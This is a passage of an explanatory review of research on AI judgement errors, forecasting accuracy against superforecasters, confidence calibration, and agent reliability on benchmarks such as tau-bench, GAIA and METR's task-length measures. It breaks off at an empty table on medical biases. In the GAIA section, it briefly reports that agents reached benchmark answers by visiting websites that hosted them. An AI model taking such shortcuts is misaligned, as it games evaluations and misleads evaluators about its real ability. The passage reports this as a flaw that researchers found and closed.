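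Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, compared prompts with a more direct method. Prompts that warned against bias greatly reduced the tendency to choose the first option, but made judgement biases such as anchoring slightly worse. The researchers then tried steering, which changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They gave two models pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a rule of thumb, and calculated the average difference in activations, v. While the model answered new questions, they subtracted a multiple of it:

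h′ = h − αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength of the steering. Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama-3.3-70B lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests of other abilities, but Qwen2.5-72B lost 19 points when the researchers steered it against judgement biases. The correction could therefore do more harm than the bias.

Random changes to the activations worked almost as well as the learned directions, which were only 1.6% better. A direction learned for one family of biases also worked about equally well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a particular bias. A drop in biased answers also doesn't show that the model gave more correct ones.

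The July study of agreement provides better evidence for steering, because it counted correct answers. Steering recovered only 7% to 20% of the correct answers that models had lost because of a cue, but a random direction of the same strength recovered less than 5%.

### How the predictions fared

If models pick up human biases by imitating human text, those biases should enter during pretraining. The exchange of instruction data is evidence that the base model plays a role, but OLMo shifted away from the human direction, which doesn't fit simple copying of human mistakes. A stronger test would vary the mistakes in the pretraining text and keep the architecture the same.

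Rewarding a model for human approval plausibly strengthens the mistakes its raters share, but this prediction is largely untested. None of these experiments trained one copy of a base model on ratings from people who hold a misconception and another copy on ratings from people who don't. The results on agreement show that a model can follow a user's mistake without training on any such ratings.

The prediction that checked rewards reduce errors wherever answers can be checked is too broad. Reasoning models made more consistent choices between gambles, but worked examples may have caused this rather than rewards. Models also became more susceptible to misleading cues during a stage that used checked rewards, even though the test questions had definite right answers. So rewarding correct answers on some tasks doesn't ensure that a model will keep to a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong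 one.

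## Forecasting real events and judging one's own certainty

A model can't have read the result of an election that takes place next month. Forecasting therefore avoids a problem with the classic bias experiments, whose questions a model may already have seen. A forecaster also has to give a probability, so researchers can check how certain a system was as well as whether it was right.

### The Brier score, calibration and discrimination

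The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by June scores 0.09 if it passes by then and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Exaggerating one's certainty worsens the expected score. If the bill's chance really is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has one of 0.25.

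Over many questions, the average score depends on two separate skills. Calibration is the match between the forecasts and how often the events happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. If we group the questions by forecast, the average is

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + ō(1 − ō)

Here ō is the overall share of events that happened, so the last term depends only on the questions. The calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often the events in its group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and ō.

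Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. In one set of 20 events, 18 happen, and in the other 80, 12 do.

| | Forecast for the 20 | Forecast for the 80 | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% | 15% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Carla | 60% | 50% | 0.116 | 0.09 | 0.236 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will happen. Carla separates the events as well as Ben does, yet she has the worst score because her probabilities are poorly calibrated. She could fix this by looking at her record and saying 90% whenever she would have said 60%, and 15% whenever she would have said 50%. Anna can't improve her forecasts this way, because telling the events apart better requires knowing more about each one.

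Weaker discrimination held AI forecasters back in 2024. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, compared professional forecasters with bots, automated systems built around language models. In the last quarter of that year, both the professionals and the best bot were well calibrated, but the professionals discriminated better between events that would happen and events that would not. The professionals' median forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of any of the 32 bots that had answered more than half of the questions.

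### ForecastBench

ForecastBench continually tests how well AI systems forecast events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. It compares them with superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. According to a 2015 study cited by the Hindustan Times in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

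*How well can large language models predict the future?*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in October 2025, found that the best model still trailed superforecasters. GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had dropped from second to 22nd place within a year. Model scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that models would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

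In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The evidence of equality is strongest for Cassi's system. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time, compared with 14% to 16% for the other systems. A small sample can also hide a real difference, and the institute says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

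These systems are more than single models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Some of the progress since 2025 may therefore come from better ways of searching and combining forecasts rather than better prediction by the models.

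The human forecasts in the comparison are also old, since the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with systems that answer newer questions. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that comparing AI systems with past forecasts is not the same as having them compete with people who are forecasting now. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

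### How the choice of questions affects the ranking

Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. "Market" questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them. Dataset questions favour a system that can quickly look up how often something has happened before, while market questions more often concern one-off events.

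Whether AI or superforecasters rank higher has depended on the type of question. In April 2026, some people cited a preliminary leaderboard as evidence that AI had caught up with superforecasters, but Good Judgment pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that it contained only dataset questions. On market questions, superforecasters still led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better). By July, Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on market questions too.

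But a forecaster can do well on market questions by copying the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 scored worse than the market price they had received with the question. None scored better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Without that allowance, a test that is wrong one time in twenty would pick out about 26 of 527 forecasters by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price.

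A tie between these two on market questions therefore shows that both stay close to what the crowd already believes. It doesn't show how either would do on a question with no market price. Betting is a harder test, because a forecaster profits only by being right where the market is wrong. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, bets on questions where its system disagrees with the price. According to the Hindustan Times, its $100,000 portfolio grew 6% between June and September 2026. That is a short record, and companies that lose money have less reason to publicise their results.

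Leaked answers can distort scores even more. Testing a model on live questions is slow, so developers often ask about past events and give it only information from before they happened. The outcome can still leak and raise the model's score if the model learned it during training or a search returns a page written afterwards. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably solve this. Many early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters came from tests on past events, so live tournaments are better evidence.

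### People and bots on the same live questions

In spring 2026, Metaculus gave ten professionals and 173 bots the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, combined their forecasts, and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts. For each yes-or-no question on which the event happened, the bots' score was

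100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the event. If the bots said 60% and the professionals 50%, the bots scored about 18. If the two teams agreed, the score was zero. The last column of the table converts each average into the probability that the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals rated at 80%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of a professional 80% |
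|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |

The gap between the professional and bot teams showed no sign of closing in the first four tournaments, then almost disappeared. The 2026 result rests on only 99 questions, so the true average difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −4.9 to 2.4, and either team could have been slightly better. Nine of the ten professionals still individually finished ahead of every bot.

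Extra computing power for reasoning improved the bots' forecasts. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, in which the two bots differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more did better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, for example, the average score against other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3. The systems around the models also mattered. Bots that used a simple standard prompt had reached the top ten in the earlier tournaments, but in 2026 the best of them came 18th.

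On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Winning such a large contest probably takes some luck as well as skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written during the contest by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

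These results suggest that the best AI systems of late 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. They don't establish that AI systems are better, and they cover only some kinds of forecast. Many decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would affect crime if it passed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts at the institute believed AI systems were still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting. Long-range forecasts are harder to test because researchers would have to wait decades for the outcomes.

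### Whether forecasting errors are human

Forecasters with equal scores can make different mistakes. In the spring tournament, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against relying on these differences, partly because there were only nine multiple-choice questions.

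Early bots made far fewer forecasts below 20% than professionals did. Avoiding low probabilities makes forecasts less accurate because most of the events in these tournaments don't happen. In spring 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no". Professionals' forecasts were on average 36 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, compared with 21 points for the early bots.

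This could look like a preference for "yes", but a forecaster who knows little should also avoid extreme probabilities. The standard Metaculus prompt makes it harder to tell, because it reminds the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. We can't tell from a bot that follows this advice how the model would lean without it.

People often neglect base rates, but the newest AI systems may do this less. According to Telling the Future, they can support almost every part of a forecast with historical frequencies, because they do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. People have to rely on judgement when the research would take too long. The article lists three flaws that AI forecasters share with people: they sometimes apply probability wrongly, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections. Other AI failures are less human, such as being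 unable to read some web pages that open normally for a person.

Relying on base rates can also lead people and AI systems to make the same errors. Astral Codex Ten describes how both have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would within the year solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Past frequencies are a poor guide when the pace of change is increasing. But forecasts of AI progress tend to be right or wrong together, so a series of misses may be one large mistake rather than many independent ones.

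When asked to forecast as if they expected rapid progress, AI systems raised their estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply for each. People might do the same, but the experts who described this had not compared AI systems with people.

The best available comparison of error patterns, discussed earlier, found closely correlated errors among three models, but its human figures came from different questions. The spring tournament results are consistent with models sharing errors, because adding bots to the team soon stopped helping. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, which shared errors alone wouldn't explain, but the bots added last were also the weakest.

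### Confidence in one's own answers

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and chatbots judge how likely their own answers are to be right. In five studies, both groups predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what quick sketches showed, and answered two sets of quiz questions. The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in late 2023 to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025.

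On the football games, people were right 60.6% of the time and expected 58.7%. ChatGPT was right 66.4% of the time and expected 67.1%, while Bard was right 56.7% of the time and expected 65.7%. On the Oscars, people and ChatGPT expected to get more right than they did, although the difference for ChatGPT could have been due to chance. Gemini's average estimate exactly matched its score.

In the other three studies, participants estimated their total score after a short practice round and again after the main round, with no feedback in between. The table shows how far the average estimate was above (+) or below (−) the number of correct answers, with the earlier estimate first.

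| | Sketches (20) | General trivia (22) | Questions about a university (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.7, then +0.5 | −0.4, then −1.8 | +2.5, then +1.3 |
| ChatGPT | +0.7, then +3.6 | +3.3, then +3.4 | +6.4, then +6.6 |
| Gemini | +9.1, then +13.5 | +4.9, then +6.7 | +1.1, then +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | −2.1, then −1.1 | −0.3, then +1.0 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | +1.6, then +0.5 | +3.9, then +3.4 |

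People and models were both often overconfident, but doing the task affected their estimates differently. People's individual estimates became more accurate after the sketches and, less clearly, after the university questions. They never became significantly less accurate. Gemini's estimates got worse in all three studies, and ChatGPT's got worse in two. Sonnet's improved once and got worse once, and only Haiku's improved both times.

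The most extreme case was Gemini, which on average recognised fewer than one of the 20 sketches but afterwards estimated that it had recognised about 14. A person who had failed at nearly every drawing would probably have noticed. Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on the experience of doing a task, such as how hard it was to think of an answer, and that the models had no equivalent.

The study also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50. Before the trivia quiz, people's average estimate of their total score was almost exactly right, but their confidence in individual answers scored only 0.50, so they knew roughly how many they would get right but not which ones. On the sketches, Gemini's estimate of its total was far off, but its confidence in individual answers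 scored 0.74, about the same as people's (0.79). Its confidence therefore contained some information about which answers were right, though the 0.74 is imprecise because Gemini got so few right.

Neither the models nor the people were clearly better overall. The models estimated their total scores more accurately than people did in 13 of 24 comparisons, less accurately in seven and about as accurately in four. On the football games and both quizzes, nearly everyone was poor at giving higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones.

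People and models tended to be overconfident on the same items in some tasks but not in others. For the sketches, ChatGPT's overconfidence on each word correlated at 0.91 with people's. On the university questions, all four models' overconfidence moderately matched people's. On the trivia questions, no model's overconfidence significantly matched people's, although most pairs of models matched each other. This resembles the earlier evidence that models often share errors that people don't make.

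These studies tested free versions of models that are now old. Cash and colleagues suggest that newer models had not become better at judging their own answers, but each study used a different task, so the results can't separate progress in the models from differences in difficulty. Repeated conversations with one chatbot also differ from answers given by different people, so a hundred runs give a precise estimate for that model but little evidence about models in general.

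### False answers and declining to answer

A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones could decline to give the wrong ones. The rate of false answers therefore means little without the rate of declining beside it. OpenAI's 2025 comparison, described earlier, reported both:

| Out of 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
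| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 76% | 54% |
| Score if a wrong answer loses one point | −51 | −4 |

GPT-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, gave 49 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones. If the two models had roughly the same factual knowledge, the newer one would have answered nearly all the questions it declined incorrectly. That would make it good at separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, and would explain how errors could fall so much without any gain in knowledge.

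When the newer model did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time. The last row applies the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 50%. Under this rule, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

The test used obscure facts, so the rates would be lower on ordinary questions. The rates also describe small models from 2025 and may not match those of the leading models of late 2026. They don't include the confidence each model would have stated, which users also need when deciding whether to check an answer. A user is more likely to check a wrong answer given with 55% confidence than one given with 99% confidence.

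## Repeated trials of agents on open-ended tasks

A forecast is a single answer, but an agent that rebooks a flight or searches the web takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. Researchers can't tell from one attempt whether an agent always succeeds at a task or was lucky, so they run the same task several times.

### Fifteen models on two kinds of task

Rabanser and colleagues applied their four dimensions of reliability to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models came out between March 2024 and May 2026 and include GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

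In the first benchmark, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings in a database and has to follow the airline's policies. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. The second benchmark, GAIA, is more open-ended. Its 165 questions require browsing the web, reading files and combining several pieces of information, and the agent decides where to look.

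Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the temperature to zero for the models that allow it, so differences between those models' attempts came from sources such as tiny rounding differences on the servers. They then used GPT-4o to reword each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. In another test, a fifth of the agent's calls to outside tools hit a fault, such as a timeout. A third test changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers used GPT-4o to check the record for broken rules.

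| | What the researchers measured | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated attempts | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy despite faults and changed formats | Most models already near the maximum |
| | Accuracy on reworded requests | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Predictability | Calibration | Clear improvement |
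| | Higher confidence in successes than in failures | Improvement on τ-bench, none on GAIA |
| Safety | Broken rules | Far fewer, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common |

On GAIA, agents became better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at telling which tasks they had failed. They also tended to use the same kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order.

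Overall reliability, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to the team's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although the newest models were noticeably more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks such as τ-bench's leave fewer ways to go wrong. A reworded request to an airline still leads to one of a few valid database changes, while a reworded GAIA question may send the agent on a different search. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

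GAIA's openness also made fair testing harder. When the team audited its own system, it found that agents could reach the answers, for example by visiting websites that hosted them. The team closed three such routes before publishing the final results.

The gap between accuracy and reliability partly reflects how the scores are calculated. The robustness score divides accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, so an agent that usually fails can still score high if it fails about as often when conditions change. On τ-bench, Princeton's pages list almost the same robustness for Claude 3 Haiku (0.98) and GPT-5.5 (0.97), although Haiku solved only 20.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 79.5%.

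Across both benchmarks, overall reliability ranged from 0.69 for the lowest-ranked agent, which had an accuracy of 17%, to 0.87 for the highest-ranked, which had an accuracy of 75%. The highest-ranked agent's gap to a perfect score was therefore 58% smaller than the lowest-ranked agent's for reliability and 70% smaller for accuracy. Reliability still lags behind accuracy on this measure, but by less than in the raw scores.

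### Inconsistency on the way to success

Outcome consistency, the (2p − 1)² score defined earlier, takes these values for a single task:

| Success rate on a task | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |

An agent that succeeds in 10% of trials is as consistent as one that succeeds in 90%. If an agent's success rate climbs gradually from 10% to 90%, its consistency falls to zero along the way. Low consistency may therefore mean that an agent has begun to solve tasks it used to fail every time, much as the variance share rises when a model first gets a hard question right.

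An earlier draft of the study scored any task with mixed outcomes as zero. *New Paper*, the team's post about that draft, gives a range of 30% to 75%, which is therefore not comparable with the final scores.

The final scores on Princeton's dashboard follow the pattern expected from the arithmetic, though only one agent is at the low end of accuracy. That agent solved 17% of the tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency. The ten agents with accuracies between 28% and 71% scored between 0.55 and 0.73, and the four most accurate scored between 0.81 and 0.87.

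Rabanser and colleagues thought that agents might be least consistent on GAIA's medium tasks, but for most models consistency rose or fell steadily as the tasks got harder. This is consistent with an effect of success rates. A weak agent that sometimes solves easy tasks and never solves hard ones will be more consistent on the hard ones, while a strong agent that always solves easy tasks and sometimes solves hard ones will be less consistent on them. The same effect could help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to approach a task.

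But accuracy doesn't determine consistency. Suppose that all the tasks in τ-bench were equally hard for an agent, so that its chance of success on each one equalled its overall accuracy, a. Over five attempts, its expected consistency would be (2a − 1)² + 4a(1 − a)/5. The second term appears because a few attempts can agree by luck. The table compares this with the actual scores, including those from Princeton's page for GPT-5.2:

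| | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The actual scores are much higher, so these agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks each time. GPT-5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-5.2, but it was also much more accurate, and higher accuracy at this level should raise consistency by itself. After adjusting for accuracy, GPT-5.5 was no more consistent than GPT-5.2. This supports the claim that consistency has improved little beyond what accuracy explains, although there were only 26 tasks, so different results on a few of them could change this finding.

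Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately, because capability ensures reliability only in the limit of perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. Below it, agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness, like the two described earlier that both succeed 70% of the time.

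Under the formula, consistency for a given accuracy is lowest when all tasks are equally hard. At 80% accuracy it could be as low as 0.36, but at 99% it can't be lower than 0.96. Greater capability will therefore eventually make an agent consistent on any fixed set of tasks, but not necessarily on the harder tasks that people then give it.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, and had agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted a curve predicting its chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success.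 The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon grew at a similar rate but was roughly a fifth as long.

A 50% horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though agents usually work several times faster. The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

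METR normally runs each task six times. On about two-thirds of the tasks, every attempt ended the same way. If every task had been a coin toss, that would have happened on only about 3% of them. If GPT-5 succeeded on about half its attempts at the mixed tasks, then roughly two-thirds of its failures came from tasks that it failed every time, where trying again would not have helped.

METR's newest measurements have reached the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. After correcting a mistake in its analysis in March 2026, it estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May it estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It described its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

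Even the reliable measurements apply to a particular kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and can be scored automatically. The people whose times set the human baseline had little background knowledge of each task, like new employees, so someone familiar with the project would often be faster. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks.

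### A constant chance of failure

Why should an agent that can do a one-hour task fail at a two-hour one? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a task would take a person. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

S(t) = 2<sup>−t/T</sup>

Here t is the task's length and T is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model would be exactly right if a long task consisted of many small steps, each with an independent chance of failure, and a single failure ruined the task.

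The 80% horizon should then be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, of the 50% horizon. METR's results for two Claude models allow a test. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from METR's original measurement in late 2025:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |

The predicted length is close for 3.7 Sonnet but much too long for Opus 4.5. A constant failure rate implies that Opus 4.5 would fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 20%. Opus 4.5 was therefore better at long tasks than its failure rate on short ones would suggest.

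People also succeed at long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of those that took twelve. Ord gives the prediction for twelve hours as 6.25%, but he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, and his own model requires squaring it. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts about 0.4%, and people exceed the prediction by even more than he thought.

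Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he pointed out that the curve combines people of different ability. Suppose half of a group have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of six hours. Together they succeed on 48% of 1.5-hour tasks and 12.5% of twelve-hour tasks. Each person fails at a constant rate, but the group's success rate falls much more slowly than it would if everyone failed at the same constant rate.

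In February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The new formula adds a parameter, k:

S(t) = 2<sup>−(t/T)<sup>k</sup></sup>

When k is 1, this is the original model. When k is less than 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. It was below 1 for every AI model, at around 0.6 for most, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons but much the same k. The table shows what these values imply for someone, or something, with a 50% horizon of one hour:

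| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant rate) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| k = 0.6 (typical AI model) | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 31% |

No task takes a person 0.04 seconds, so the formula can't be right for very short tasks. Ord notes that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long as the formula does. Many uses require a success rate of 99% or more, and the data don't show how long a task an agent can do that reliably. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

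With this formula, the two horizons of Opus 4.5 would imply a k of about 0.48, between the values for the typical model and for people. Ord had also expected a value closer to that of people, but the reanalysis gave Opus 4.5 a k similar to that of other models. He found this puzzling and suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

A k below 1 also doesn't establish that agents make mistakes less often as they work. The curve compares tasks of different lengths and uses only whether each attempt succeeded, so it doesn't show when in an attempt the mistakes happen. Some tasks may be easier per minute than others, which would produce the same pattern as the group of people with two half-lives. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that these differences are large.

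### Errors that lead to more errors

To find out whether mistakes accumulate, researchers have to follow an attempt step by step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately simple task. They gave a model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistake was a failure to carry out a known procedure.

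Models that were almost perfect on a single step became less accurate over many turns. Either the growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors, and compared accuracy at the same later turn. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones when a long record was correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Errors in the record did not have this effect on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on.

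Training on text encourages this behavior. A page with several wrong sums is more likely than a correct page to contain another, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to another error there. The result also fits Chakrabarti's finding that unsupported claims in long answers tend to follow one another. People can lose concentration after a mistake, but they often become more careful, and they usually get better at a simple procedure with practice.

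This seems to conflict with a failure rate that declines during a task, but the tasks differ. An agent that writes software can run its code, see an error message and fix the problem, while an agent keeping a running total gets no such warning when the total is wrong. METR's results also come from tasks of unequal difficulty, which could hide a failure rate that rises within each task.

Sinha and colleagues also explain why small gains in accuracy matter more for long tasks than they seem to. If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, that number rises to 693. Single-step accuracy would improve by less than one percentage point, but the agent could complete tasks ten times as long.

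### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test from March 2026, puts an agent into small turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. At least two people with no special training solved each of the 135 games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

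The most common problem was that the models identified what individual actions did but didn't combine the observations. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth step that one action turned a container and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring to reproduce the target picture.

The models also mistook new games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for *Breakout*, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves on that theory. According to The Decoder, a person who knew *Breakout* would almost never make this mistake. Models made a similar mistake on the altered Monty Hall problem, where they gave the correct solution to a more familiar puzzle.

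Success could also reinforce a wrong theory. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game using the theory that a click would teleport its character. The game was actually about pushing and matching shapes, but the first level was simple enough to solve anyway. Opus 4.7 carried the theory into the second level, kept clicking on targets and got stuck. This error looks more human, since people also keep trusting a method that worked by luck.

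Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory early and keep to it, right or wrong. GPT-5.5 tended to consider more theories and was more likely to find the right one, but often didn't act on it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect and then considered *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi. Some of this evidence is the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their moves. To show that these errors differ from human ones, researchers would also need a record of how people go wrong in the same games.

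The analysis covers only two models, both from spring 2026. Their low scores don't establish that such games are beyond language models in general, and the analysis can't show which of these errors later models still make.

### Work without an answer key

A game still has a definite winning state, but METR points out that most jobs tend to involve other people and standards of success that a program can't score. In follow-up work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when the assessment covers the whole result instead of only what a program can check. An agent can therefore become very reliable at the parts of a project that have a test, such as writing code that runs, while the whole project still fails.

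## Errors in professional judgement and everyday use

There is no answer key for judgements such as whether a patient should have surgery or how likely a defendant is to be guilty. Researchers can still test these judgements by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the answer changes. Psychologists tested professionals this way long before language models existed, so models' results can be compared with theirs.

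### Ten biases in medical advice

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro medical cases that tested ten biases. Each case had two versions with the same clinical facts. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that the models answered in the roles of 500 imaginary clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and place of work. GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases. These are three of them, with the exception in the last row:

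| Bias | Difference between the versions | GPT-4's answer | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
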